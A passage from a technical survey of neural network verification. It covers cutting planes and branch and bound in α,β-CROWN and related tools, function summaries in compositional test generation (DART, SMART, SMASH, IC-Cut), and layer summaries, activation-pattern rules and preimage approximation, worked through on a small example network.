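A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that removes impossible values from the relaxation while keeping every value the network can produce. In the example, a + b is never more than 2. Since 2 − a − b is then never negative, the verifier can add a multiple of it to its earlier bound:

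y ≤ (11/6)a + (5/6)b + 1 + (5/6)(2 − a − b) = a + 8/3.

Because a is at most 2, this gives a bound of 4.67, which proves the property without splitting. If the verifier also uses the cut to lower the limit on c's pre-activation to 1, the bound becomes exactly 4.

Cuts can also include the binary variables. For instance, d can be active only if a is, so d's variable can never exceed a's. GCP-CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, lets linear bounds use cuts that involve any layer and any of these variables. A mixed-integer solver generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own splitting switched off, while the GPU works through the subproblems. The verifier handles the easiest subproblems first so that the harder ones can use cuts that arrive later.

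Zhang et al. and Wang et al. report results for the same 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network. A timeout counts as the full one-hour limit in the average time.

| Method | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
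| GCP-CROWN with cuts, FSB | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The first three rows come from different programs, so they do not isolate the effect of each idea. The later comparisons isolate it better. Changing the branching rule roughly halved the time, and adding cuts to the same code made it 29 times faster with about 80 times fewer subproblems. Linear programming used few subproblems largely because it was slow and often ran out of time.

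Cuts helped less on some harder networks. On one CIFAR-10 network they raised the share of images proved robust from 41.5 to 47.5 percent. On another, the share rose only from 46.5 to 48.5 percent while the average time increased from 32 to 58 seconds.

### Learning from finished subproblems

A finished subproblem can help with the others. In the example, the bound is 2 when a is inactive, so a must be active in any counterexample to "y is at most 5". This can be written as an inequality that forces a's binary variable to be 1. A verified subproblem that fixes several neurons shows only that at least one of them must be in a different state in any counterexample. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), uses relationships among neurons in verified subproblems to create new inequalities, called cuts, so it does not depend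 on a mixed-integer solver for them.

NeuralSAT applies the same principle in logical form. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, it combines bounds on the network with conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in logic solvers. One part of the tool chooses neuron states, and the other checks whether a counterexample with those states is possible. If not, the tool records a clause that forbids the combination and skips every later branch containing it. This helps most when only a few of the fixed states caused the conflict, because a shorter clause rules out more branches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses conflicts in later queries.

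Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses linear bounds to discard part of an unfinished subproblem. From the earlier bound, any counterexample to "y is at most 5" would have to satisfy

(4/3)x1 + (1/2)x2 + 11/3 > 5.

Since neither input exceeds 1, this requires x1 above 0.625 and x2 above 0. The remaining box covers about 9 percent of the square, and a is stable throughout it. Recomputing the linear bounds on this box gives about 4.29, which completes the proof without a split. Kaulen and colleagues report that clipping reduced both problem size and total running time by more than 50 percent when α,β-CROWN checked Lyapunov functions.

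According to Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition report, the current α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, split constraints and both sources of cuts, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

### Computing the same bounds faster

Branch and bound may compute bounds for the same network thousands of times. The weights and the connections between neurons do not change, but Singh and colleagues found that existing programs repeat much of the work of deciding which blocks of numbers to multiply and how to store the results. On a GPU, the arithmetic can finish so quickly that these decisions become the bottleneck.

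The Scepter system makes most of those decisions once for each network architecture and generates a program that does the remaining arithmetic. The same program works for different weights and input sets. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same bounds as the general method, so its only advantages are speed and lower memory use.

Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds, a widely used form of linear bounds, 5.69 times faster on average than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN. It completed the analysis on VGG-16, an image network with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000. Completing the analysis does not mean the bounds are tight enough to prove a useful property. However, in a separate test where both tools used the same input-splitting procedure, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA reached the 25-second limit.

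### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can make later proofs easier, because the weights determine how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds become. One method penalizes neurons whose computed range includes zero. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues introduced such a penalty in 2019 and reported that it made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gains from making the weights sparse.

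Another method trains the network using interval bounds. For each training image, it computes bounds on the scores over a small box around the image, then adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest even in the worst case those bounds allow. If training succeeds, verification needs little or no splitting, because these quick bounds are already enough for a proof.

Making neurons stable makes the network less flexible. In the example, adding 2 to the bias of b would keep b active throughout the square, but it would also remove the bend that b adds to the function. If every neuron were stable on the whole input set, the network would be affine there and easy to verify, but it could not learn anything more complicated. Robustness training only requires neurons to be stable near each image, so the function can still bend between images. Larger boxes leave less room for these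 bends.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues measured the trade-off in their 2018 work on training with interval bounds. Their CIFAR-10 network classified about half of the test images correctly, and on about 32 percent it was provably robust to changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel. Ordinary training gives well over 90 percent accuracy on the same images but almost no provable robustness to changes of that size.

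Xu and colleagues also suggest balancing the signs of the weights. Their analysis predicts that worst-case solving time is shortest when unstable neurons feed the next layer through equal numbers of positive and negative weights. They have no experimental evidence yet that such networks are easier to verify in practice.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, makes a network more robust but does not necessarily make it easy to verify. Wang and colleagues used an MNIST network trained this way in their comparison with the semidefinite method. Linear bounds alone proved robustness for 1 percent of the images, and splitting raised this to 70.5 percent. Adding cuts raised it to 72 percent, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 76.5 percent.

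## How do function summaries limit path explosion in ordinary software?

Software testers face the same path explosion in large programs. One remedy is to analyse each function once, store a description of what it does, called a summary, and use that summary wherever the program calls the function.

### Dynamic test generation

Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, describe a tool that finds a program's paths by running it. DART stands for directed automated random testing, and concolic testing of networks follows the same loop. Their example is a function of two whole numbers that fails if x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. A random 32-bit x meets the second condition about once in 4.3 billion tries. DART needs two runs:

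1. It runs the function on random values, x = 269,167,349 and y = 889,801,541, and records the outcome of each test: x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10.
2. It reverses the last outcome and passes the conditions x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10 to a solver, which returns x = 10. The second run uses this value and triggers the failure.

Running the real program also helps with code that a solver cannot handle. For example, a branch may depend on whether x equals a scrambled version of y, and no solver can reverse the scrambling. DART runs the program once, reads the scrambled value and sets x to it in the next run.

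Every failure that DART finds is real. If the search ends without finding one, and the solver could handle every condition, the program has no failures. But the search needs one run per path, and the numbers of paths through successive function calls multiply together.

### Testing each function once

Godefroid (2007), in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, extended DART with summaries. The new algorithm, SMART, works like this:

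1. Run the program until some function returns.
2. Stay with that function and reverse its branch outcomes one at a time, as DART does, until no new path through it remains.
3. For each path, record a precondition on the function's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Join these records with "or" to form the summary.
4. Return to the calling function. At any later call that meets a recorded precondition, add the summary to the path condition and leave the function's branches alone.

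Godefroid's example calls a small function 100 times:

```
is_positive(x):
    if x > 0: return 1
    return 0

main(s1, ..., s100):
    count = is_positive(s1) + ... + is_positive(s100)
    if count == 3: error
```

SMART spends two runs on is_positive and obtains the summary

(x > 0 and result = 1) or (x ≤ 0 and result = 0).

It then needs one run for each outcome of the final test. DART has to run every combination of signs:

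| Calls | Runs with DART | Runs with SMART | Paths that reach the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 | 120 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 | 161,700 |

If a program has n functions with at most b paths each, SMART needs at most nb runs, while the number of runs DART needs can grow exponentially in nb.

SMART starts from the top of the program and summarises a function only when a run reaches it. Godefroid argues that starting with the lowest-level functions, though simpler, would produce many summaries for inputs that the program never passes to them, because each function would be tested on every conceivable input. This approach could also miss behaviour that depends on special values, such as a particular scrambled number, which the real callers would have supplied.

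SMART needs fewer runs than DART but loses no coverage. Godefroid proved that SMART ends without finding a bug if and only if DART does, provided that both use a solver for the same kinds of constraint. The proof also assumes that the solver can decide every condition in the program, that every run terminates and that no function calls itself, although known techniques can remove the last restriction. If the solver cannot decide some conditions, the two searches may try different random values and cover different paths, but any failure that SMART reports is still real.

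### What the solver still has to do

For each of the 100 calls to is_positive, the solver must choose one of two outcomes so that count = 3. This is easy here because any of the 161,700 suitable combinations will do. In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the summaries.

The example network shows the limit of this saving. Its program contains the same if-statement four times, so it could call a single function, relu(z), with the summary

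(z > 0 and result = z) or (z ≤ 0 and result = 0).

With a final test for y > 3.5, DART has 11 paths to run, because inputs in regions 1011 and 1111 can fall on either side of the test. SMART needs four runs, but its last query gives the solver four either-or choices, one per ReLU. Katz and colleagues found this encoding workable only for very small networks. Summarizing individual ReLUs removes the repeated runs but leaves the 2ⁿ combinations to the solver.

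### May and must summaries

SMART's summaries describe paths that real runs have taken, so they can show that a failure is reachable, but an incomplete set of them cannot show that it is unreachable. Godefroid, Nori, Rajamani and Tetali therefore combined two kinds of summary in a tool called SMASH (*Compositional May-Must Program Analysis*, 2010).

- A **may summary** pairs a set of inputs with a set containing every output that the function can produce from them. It is an over-approximation and serves for proofs.
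- A **must summary** pairs a set of inputs with a set of outputs, each of which at least one of those inputs produces. It is an under-approximation and serves for finding failures.

The first layer of the example network can be treated as the function. "Every input in the square gives a + b ≤ 2" is a may summary. Since a and b are never negative, c is then at most 1 and d at most 2, so y is at most 5. "Some input in the square gives a = 2 and b = 0" is a must summary. The second layer maps these values to y = 4, which disproves the claim that y is at most 3.5.

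SMASH breaks a property into questions of the form "can this function start in set P and end in set Q?" The answer is yes if a stored must summary has inputs that all lie in P and at least one output in Q. The answer is no if a stored may summary has inputs that include all of P and no outputs in Q. If no stored summary applies, SMASH analyses the function and stores a new one.

May and must summaries can each reduce the work needed for the other. Suppose a function returns bar(i) + 1 when j is positive and i + 1 otherwise, and the program fails if the result is 1 for i = 0. The function bar has a huge number of paths, but a may summary already establishes that bar(0) is never 0. SMASH can therefore ignore the branch that calls bar and find the failure on the other branch, with any j that is zero or negative. Conversely, if a must summary shows that a branch can be reached, SMASH doesn't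 have to try to prove it unreachable.

Godefroid and colleagues tested SMASH on 69 Windows device drivers with 342,000 lines of code, allowing 30 minutes for each of 2,301 checks. SMASH took 44 hours and timed out on nine checks, while an earlier tool with both kinds of analysis but no summaries took 117 hours and timed out on 61. Both tools found 64 bugs, so SMASH's 52 additional verdicts were all proofs.

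On 16 of the drivers, they also tried each kind of summary alone. The runs took about 55 hours in total without summaries, 42 with only may summaries, 29 with only must summaries and 8 with both. When SMASH proved a property, about a third of the summaries it used were must summaries, and when it found a bug, about a third were may summaries.

### Summaries on demand

SMART explores every path of a function before returning to the caller, even if one path would be enough. *Demand-Driven Compositional Symbolic Execution* (Anand, Godefroid and Tillmann, 2008) allows incomplete summaries, with a placeholder for each branch that no run has taken yet. Given a target such as a failing assertion, the method first looks for a route that uses only known paths. It sends a run through a placeholder only if no such route exists, and it skips any placeholder that cannot lead to the target.

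In one example, a program fails if p is positive and abs(p) > abs(q). The function abs has three paths, and a first run with p = q = 1 takes only the one for positive numbers. From that path alone, the solver can find the failing input p = 2, q = 1 without exploring the other two.

One test program fails if a string contains four particular words, and it has hundreds of millions of paths. The demand-driven method found the failure in 37 runs and 65 seconds. Ordinary test generation reached its limit of 20,000 runs after 705 seconds without finding it. But the demand-driven method's formulas were harder to solve, and each run took 1.75 seconds on average instead of a few hundredths of a second. On another program, the method needed about a sixteenth as many runs (74 instead of 1,207) but was only three times faster.

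### Keeping summaries correct

A change to the program can make a stored summary wrong. In *Statically Validating Must Summaries for Incremental Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, Godefroid, Lahiri and Rubio-González (2011) check old summaries against the new code without running it, so testers need to recompute only the summaries that fail. Their checks range from simple comparisons of the program text to proofs by a theorem prover. They tried the checks on three large Windows applications.

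Summaries can also be wrong from the start. In *Specification-Driven Generation of Summaries for Symbolic Execution*, Gonçalves, Ramos and colleagues (2026) call summaries the standard solution to path explosion in symbolic execution tools, but developers still write most of them by hand. Earlier work had checked 37 summaries from three tools and found bugs in 24. One buggy summary, for a string comparison function, kept comparing characters after the strings had ended, so it could return −1 instead of 0 for two empty strings followed by different leftover characters. Because it leaves out the real result and adds an impossible one, it is unsafe both for proofs and for finding failures. Gonçalves and colleagues' tool, SumGen, generates summaries from a specification of the function, and it produced 131 summaries for 47 C library functions.

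### Choosing which functions to summarise

Summaries of real functions can become so large that using them takes more time than they save. Christakis and Godefroid (2015), in *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, call it an open question when, where and how this kind of decomposition is worthwhile. For their analysis of the Windows code that reads animated cursors, they chose by hand a few functions with simple interfaces. Many functions in this code return only "success" or "failure". After a success, the parser moves on to a new part of the file, and the path that led there no longer matters.

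Christakis and Godefroid, in *IC-Cut*, automated the choice. IC-Cut starts with the lowest-level functions it has seen in sample runs, and summarises a function only if it meets two conditions:

- No earlier test in the program has restricted those of its inputs that depend on the file.
- The rest of the program tests at most one of the values that it produces.

The summary then lists only the function's fixed inputs. If a function that tests whether x < y is called with y = 0 and an unrestricted x, IC-Cut stores "y = 0". At the next call with y = 0, IC-Cut runs the function normally, without exploring its branches, and treats the result as a new unknown. If the program later tests a second value from the same function, IC-Cut discards the summary and analyses the function again as part of its caller.

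This shortcut can miss paths, because the function's actual result may rule out a branch that another result would have allowed. The failures it finds are still real. On the cursor parser, the best version of IC-Cut compared with the standard search as follows:

| | Standard search | IC-Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,880 minutes (the limit) | 1,292 minutes |
| Distinct exceptions found | 5 | 9 |
| Instructions covered in the two main parsing libraries | 7,889 | 7,894 |
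| Instructions covered elsewhere | 41,519 | 37,146 |

IC-Cut found more faults in less than half the time. It covered just as much of the code that matters most for security, and about 10 percent less of the rest. But in preliminary runs on two other image parsers, few functions qualified for summaries (16 of 140 for GIF files and 27 of 204 for JPEG files), and the prototype could not fully handle parsers of that size.

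### When summaries pay, and whether networks qualify

These experiments suggest that a summary saves work when the function has a narrow interface, the program calls it repeatedly, and a short formula describes what it does.

Neural networks lack the narrow interfaces that summaries rely on. A cursor-parsing function may pass on a single "success" or "failure", but each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network passes 50 numbers to the next, any of which can affect which neurons activate there. Even the tiny example network would violate IC-Cut's rules, because its first layer produces two values that later ReLUs test, and the inputs of its second layer depend on what happened in the first.

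A feed-forward network runs each layer once per input, and each layer has its own weights, so a layer summary computed for one query cannot be reused within that query. It can be reused only in further queries or for related networks.

Splitting a program into functions can reduce the number of runs even when it calls each function only once, because the path counts of the parts add instead of multiplying. The gain may be small. In Godefroid's example, a program makes one call to a function that searches a string of up to n characters. DART needs 3n − 1 runs and SMART needs 2n + 3, or 299 and 203 for n = 100. In the example network, each of the two layers has four patterns on its own, so there are eight cases to record instead of nine regions to visit. The solver must still determine which of the 16 combinations are possible.

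An exact summary is also far too long for larger layers. A layer of 50 ReLUs can have up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns if it can receive any input. Listing one layer's patterns in isolation could therefore take much more work than listing the roughly 40,000 regions that Yarbrough and colleagues found in a whole ACAS Xu network over a bounded set of inputs.

A description can still be short if it does not have to be exact. The may summary a + b ≤ 2 replaces all four cases of the example's first layer with one inequality and is precise enough for the proof above.

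## How can part of a network be summarised over a continuous input space?

In the example network, the may summary a + b ≤ 2 replaced the first layer in a proof that y is at most 5. Here the first layer is the module, and its output (a, b) is the interface. Module summaries can take several forms, which differ in what they store, how much computation they need and what they leave out.

### Why a list of test results is not enough

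A module with ten on-off inputs has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a table of results can describe it completely. A layer that takes real numbers has infinitely many. Tests at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6) give (a, b) = (0.8, 0) and (1, 0), but they don't determine the outputs in between, because three extra ReLUs could add a narrow spike there without changing either result.

A limit on the module's slope rules out such spikes. In every region of the example, the absolute values of the coefficients of x1 and x2 add up to at most 6, so changing each input by up to 0.1 changes y by at most 0.6. Suppose we divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid and test the centre of each cell. The highest result is y = 3.4, at (0.9, 0.9). Every allowed input is within 0.1 of some centre in both coordinates, so y is at most 3.4 + 0.6 = 4 everywhere. With the same spacing, five inputs would need 100,000 tests, and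 a 784-pixel image would need 10⁷⁸⁴.

A test result is a valid must summary even without a slope limit. For example, the earlier witness (1, 1) gives (a, b) = (2, 0) and disproves "y is at most 3.5". Such a witness takes one forward pass to compute and four numbers to store, but it gives no information about other inputs.

A must summary can also cover a continuous set. When a and b are both active, a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, so x1 = (a + b)/2 and x2 = (a − b)/2. Every pair with a > 0, b > 0 and a + b ≤ 2 therefore comes from an allowed input. This lets a tester search for failures using the second layer alone. For example, the pair (1.9, 0.1) gives y = 3.8, and the formulas convert it to the counterexample (1, 0.9).

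This is harder in a wider layer. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network turns five inputs into 50 values, so almost all combinations of 50 values are unreachable. A search that picks the values freely would nearly always pick an unreachable combination.

### Boxes and linear relations

A proof needs a may summary. The simplest is a box, which here contains every pair (a, b) with both values between 0 and 2. The box includes the unreachable pair (2, 2), which gives y = 6, so we cannot use the box to prove that y is at most 5, even if we analyse the second layer exactly.

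Linear relations between inputs and outputs keep some of these connections. The upper lines used for bound propagation, a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, are a summary of this kind. They exclude (2, 2) but still allow (2, 1) at the input (1, 1), where b is really 0. Adding a + b ≤ 2 to the box excludes both pairs. With an exact analysis of the second layer, the three summaries give these bounds:

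| Summary of layer one | Worst pair allowed | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Box | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Upper line for each neuron | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Box and a + b ≤ 2 | (2, 0) | 4 |

The last bound is the true maximum, because the box and the relation together contain exactly the reachable pairs.

For a layer of 50 neurons with 50 inputs, a box takes 100 numbers, while an upper and a lower linear bound for each neuron take 5,100. Relations among several neurons can be much tighter, but there are 1,225 pairs alone, and most of them may not help the proof.

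A relation that includes the inputs can be reused to get tighter bounds on smaller input sets. In the example, a + b ≤ x1 + 1 holds on the whole square and implies a + b ≤ 2. On the left half, where x1 ≤ 0, it implies a + b ≤ 1, so c is inactive there. This does not follow from a + b ≤ 2 alone, because that bound does not depend on x1.

Logic solvers can extract useful relations from a proof by a method called Craig interpolation. It applies to two conditions that contradict each other. An interpolant follows from one condition, contradicts the other and uses only the variables they share. For the example, take these two conditions:

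- The input lies in the square, and layer one computes a and b from it.
- Layer two computes y from a and b, and y is above 5.

The shared variables are a and b, so any interpolant is a may summary of layer one that is precise enough for this property. One interpolant is "b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 2".

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use interpolation to explain classifications. They start from one input and compute a condition on the inputs that guarantees the same label. The condition can combine linear inequalities in any way, so it can follow a slanted boundary, which a box cannot do. The formulas are large, and an earlier version of the method did not scale to networks with many layers.

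To make the solver's task easier, Kolárik and colleagues fixed some neurons in the state they have at the chosen input. The condition may then cover fewer inputs, but its guarantee still holds. In a smaller experiment, they treated the layers as successive steps of a process and had a solver look for relations among the neurons at each step. Fixing neuron states let the solver finish problems on which it had previously run out of time.

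### Exact tables

An exact table lists each activation pattern of a module with its conditions and its affine formula. The example needs four rows for each layer:

| Layer one | Condition | (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| a and b active | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) |
| only a active | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 + x2, 0) |
| only b active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | (0, x1 − x2) |
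| neither active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0) |

| Layer two | Condition | y |
|---|---|---|
| c and d active | a + b > 1, a > b | 3a + b − 2 |
| only c active | a + b > 1, a ≤ b | 2a + 2b − 2 |
| only d active | a + b ≤ 1, a > b | a − b |
| neither active | a + b ≤ 1, a ≤ b | 0 |

These tables are exact, so they can be used both to prove properties and to find failures. Substituting the first row of layer one into the first row of layer two gives 3(x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 2 = 4x1 + 2x2 − 2, the formula for pattern 1111.

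Combining the tables is difficult because their eight rows still form 16 pairs to check. Ten modules with four rows each would need only 40 rows, but these would form more than a million combinations.

### Summaries of blocks of layers

Linear relations avoid this growth because they give each output one upper and one lower formula, whatever the activation pattern. They can also summarise several layers at once, which helps in deep networks, where back-substitution becomes slow. DeepPoly bounds each neuron by substituting back through all earlier layers, so its running time for n layers of N neurons grows in proportion to n²N³.

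Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, shorten this work with a tool called BBPoly:

1. Divide the network into blocks, for example of three layers each.
2. For each neuron at the end of a block, substitute back to the start of the block. Store the resulting upper and lower formulas as the block's summary, and delete the formulas for the layers inside it.
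3. When back-substitution from a later layer reaches the end of a block, use the summary to jump to the start in one step.

The jumps alone reduce the time only by a constant factor, since later layers still have to cross more blocks. BBPoly can also stop after a fixed number of steps, counting each jump as one, and use the ranges already known. The time then grows in proportion to nN³. Stopping early makes the bounds looser, but in tests on smaller networks each further step back improved them less than the one before. The last layer of a block always continues to the start of the block, so that the block's summary is complete.

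A variant writes every summary in terms of the network's inputs. It substitutes back to the start of a block, then applies the previous block's summary once to reach the inputs. After that, it can delete the earlier summaries. This also takes time proportional to nN³, without a separate limit on the number of steps.

The example network shows where a block summary loses precision. Let the block end just before the second layer's ReLUs, and write p and q for the pre-activations of c and d. The upper formulas in the summary are

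p ≤ x1 + 1 and q ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1.

The upper lines for c and d give y ≤ (4/3)(p + 1) + q/2 + 1. Substituting the summary into this gives

y ≤ (19/12)x1 + (1/4)x2 + 25/6,

which is at most 6. Ordinary back-substitution gave 5.5. The difference comes from b, which raises p and lowers q. Ordinary back-substitution combines these two effects before it bounds b. The summary bounds p and q separately, using a high value of b for p and a low one for q, although b has only one value at any input. Zhong and colleagues illustrate their method on a very similar network, where the bound also rises from 5.5 to 6.

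They tested robustness on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a 24-core CPU and blocks of three layers. The table shows how many images each method proved robust and the average time per image, for one box size ε per network:

| Network | Neurons | ε | DeepPoly | Block summaries | Summaries over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers | 1,610 | 0.01 | 67 (3.6 s) | 18 (3.2 s) | 12 (3.1 s) |
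| MNIST, 6 layers | 3,000 | 0.02 | 89 (8.0 s) | 82 (6.1 s) | 82 (6.0 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,544 | 0.14 | 81 (139 s) | 77 (78 s) | 74 (78 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 31 (91 s) | 31 (42 s) | 31 (38 s) |

On the convolutional networks, block summaries roughly halved the time and lost few proofs at these settings. The loss was greater when DeepPoly itself could prove little. At ε = 0.16, for example, the number of proofs on the larger MNIST network fell from 28 to 10. On the nine-layer network, summaries lost most of the proofs and saved less than half a second per image. Lengthening the blocks to five layers raised the number of images BBPoly proved robust on that network from 18 to 37, and it took no longer.

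The savings were much larger on residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. BBPoly used the groups of layers between these connections as blocks. The next table covers images that the networks classified correctly, with ε = 8/255:

| Network | Neurons | Images | Block summaries, four steps | Summaries over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | 41 | 35 proved (67 min each) | 36 proved (29 min each) |
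| ResNet18 | 558,000 | 46 | 29 proved (54 min each) | 29 proved (16 min each) |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | 39 | 21 proved (42 min each) | 22 proved (22 min each) |

DeepPoly proved none of these images robust within its three-hour limit. When Zhong and colleagues let it continue on one ResNet18 image, it took about 41 hours. On one image, summaries over the inputs also reduced peak memory from 20.6 to 11.4 gigabytes.

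These three networks were trained with DiffAI, which makes robustness easier to prove, so the success rates would probably be lower on ordinary networks. A GPU version of DeepPoly can also analyse networks of this size without losing precision. Zhong and colleagues expect block summaries to speed up that version too, but they tested them only on the CPU version.

### Rules about activation patterns

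Other summaries describe only some of a module's behaviour but link it directly to the output. In the example, if c is inactive, then a + b ≤ 1. Since b is never negative, a is at most 1, and so are d and y. The rule "if c is inactive, y is at most 1" fixes the state of only one of the four neurons and covers five of the nine activation regions.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, find such rules from data:

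1. Run the network on many inputs. Record which neurons in a chosen layer are active and whether the output meets the desired condition.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the result from the neuron states.
3. Take a path through the tree on which every recorded input meets the condition. The neuron states along this path form a candidate rule.
4. Use a verifier to check the rule for all inputs, including those outside the data.
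5. If the check fails, fix more neurons in the layer and try again, or discard the rule.

A rule of this kind can split a proof in two. To prove that precondition A implies postcondition B, we find a pattern S in a middle layer and prove "A implies S" and "S implies B". The first proof involves only the layers up to S, and we can reuse the second for any other precondition that implies S. For example, to prove that y is at most 1 when x1 ≤ 0, we use the relation a + b ≤ x1 + 1 to show that c is inactive on this half of the square, then apply the rule for c.

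Gopinath and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network, using 384,221 recorded inputs. One property requires the network to output "clear of conflict" for a range of encounters with an intruder at least 36,000 feet away. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove it directly. The split proof took seven minutes, two for the first part and five for the second. But the second part succeeded only once the pattern fixed the states of 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer. The split worked because every input covered by the property puts those 48 neurons in the same states.

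On two other properties, no single pattern covered all the recorded inputs in the precondition. The input set was divided into many smaller cases, which were checked in parallel. For one property, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The checks on the part covered by the pattern took an hour, and the longest check on the rest took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Because many checks ran at once, these times do not show how much total computation the method saved.

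The choice of layer also matters, because a pattern in an early layer may cover very few inputs, while one near the output may be little more than the output condition itself. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) provides a tool that automates the method and also allows thresholds on neuron values, such as "this value is at most 5.02". For an MNIST classifier, the tool found a rule for the digit 5 that covered 4,332 training images, and the verifier Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The rule applied to the ten neurons of the last layer, so almost none of the network remained to analyse.

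A rule for the digit 2 in the previous layer was harder to prove. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits but timed out on the other three, and the attempt took 20 minutes. The proofs also cover only a box around the training images that fit the rule and a box around their values in the layer. When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows these boxes, if necessary to a single image. A successful proof may therefore cover far fewer inputs than the original rule.

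Without a proof, a rule may not hold beyond the data that produced it. Prophecy also searched for signs of errors in CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. All the images in the training data that fitted one rule were misclassified, but only 36 percent of the new images that fitted it were misclassified.

Removing unnecessary neurons from a rule makes it cover more inputs. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) free one neuron at a time and use a verifier to check whether the rule still holds. They test this on a two-dimensional slice of an ACAS Xu network's input space where the correct advice is "weak left". Verified boxes around three reference inputs covered 4.23 percent of the area. A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.36 percent, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43 percent.

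Each removal requires another verification, so Geng and colleagues also developed a faster method that uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons are necessary and calls the verifier only at the end. They applied it to VGG-19, an image network, but could not verify the resulting patterns because the network was too large for the verifier.

### Working back from an output condition

A summary can also start from the output. The preimage of an output condition is the set of all inputs whose outputs meet it. For the second layer of the example, the preimage of "y is at most 5" consists of the non-negative pairs with

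3a + b ≤ 7 and a + b ≤ 3.5.

The first layer satisfies these inequalities, as required. Since a + b ≤ 2 and b ≥ 0, the value of 3a + b is at most 6.

An exact preimage can consist of a separate polyhedron for every activation region, so computing it is intractable for large networks. Linear bounds can be used to approximate it. For the whole example network, y is at most (4/3)x1 + (1/2)x2 + 11/3, so any input for which this formula is at most 3.5 must meet the condition "y is at most 3.5". These inputs form an under-approximation of the preimage. They make up 43.75 percent of the square, although the condition holds on about 99.6 percent. The rest of the square contains every failure, as well as many inputs that meet the condition.

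Splitting improves the approximation, as it does in branch and bound. If we split on b and use the bounds for the two halves, the guaranteed part grows to about 73 percent of the square. *PREMAP* (2024) automates this for both under- and over-approximations. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) explains that an over-approximation needs the opposite linear bounds, and that the goal is then to make the resulting set as small as possible.

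PREMAP2, the tool in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), chooses the part where the approximation is furthest from the true preimage and splits it on an unstable neuron. It then tightens the ranges in both earlier and later layers. It estimates the share of the preimage covered so far by running the network on random inputs from each part. The set it returns is guaranteed, but its size is only an estimate. With 2,000 samples, the confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide in most tests.

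Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on a set of small control tasks. In tests on image classifiers, they let the pixels in one small rectangle take any colour, to represent a sticker or a patch of glare. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 finished three times as many of the harder cases as PREMAP did. The images were 32 × 32 pixels and the rectangles at most 6 × 6, so most of each image stayed fixed.

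When a property fails for a few inputs, a preimage approximation still shows where the property holds and roughly how large that area is. An ordinary verifier would report only the counterexample, but it can stop once it finds one, while PREMAP2 has to keep splitting.

### Networks with curved activation functions

All these methods rely on a ReLU having only two linear pieces. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each unit has its own curved activation function, learned during training. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises each curve by a few straight pieces and a limit on the error.

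For example, suppose a unit computes z² for z between −1 and 1. Two straight pieces through (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) form the function |z|, which equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The curve lies at most 1/4 below |z|, so a verifier can replace z² with two ReLUs minus an unknown error between 0 and 1/4. With k equal pieces, the error is at most 1/k², but more pieces make the verification problem harder.

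The method decides how many pieces each unit should get:

1. For each unit, calculate the smallest possible error for every number of pieces.
2. Estimate how strongly an error in that unit can affect the output.
3. Divide a fixed total number of pieces among the units so that the sum of their weighted errors is as small as possible.

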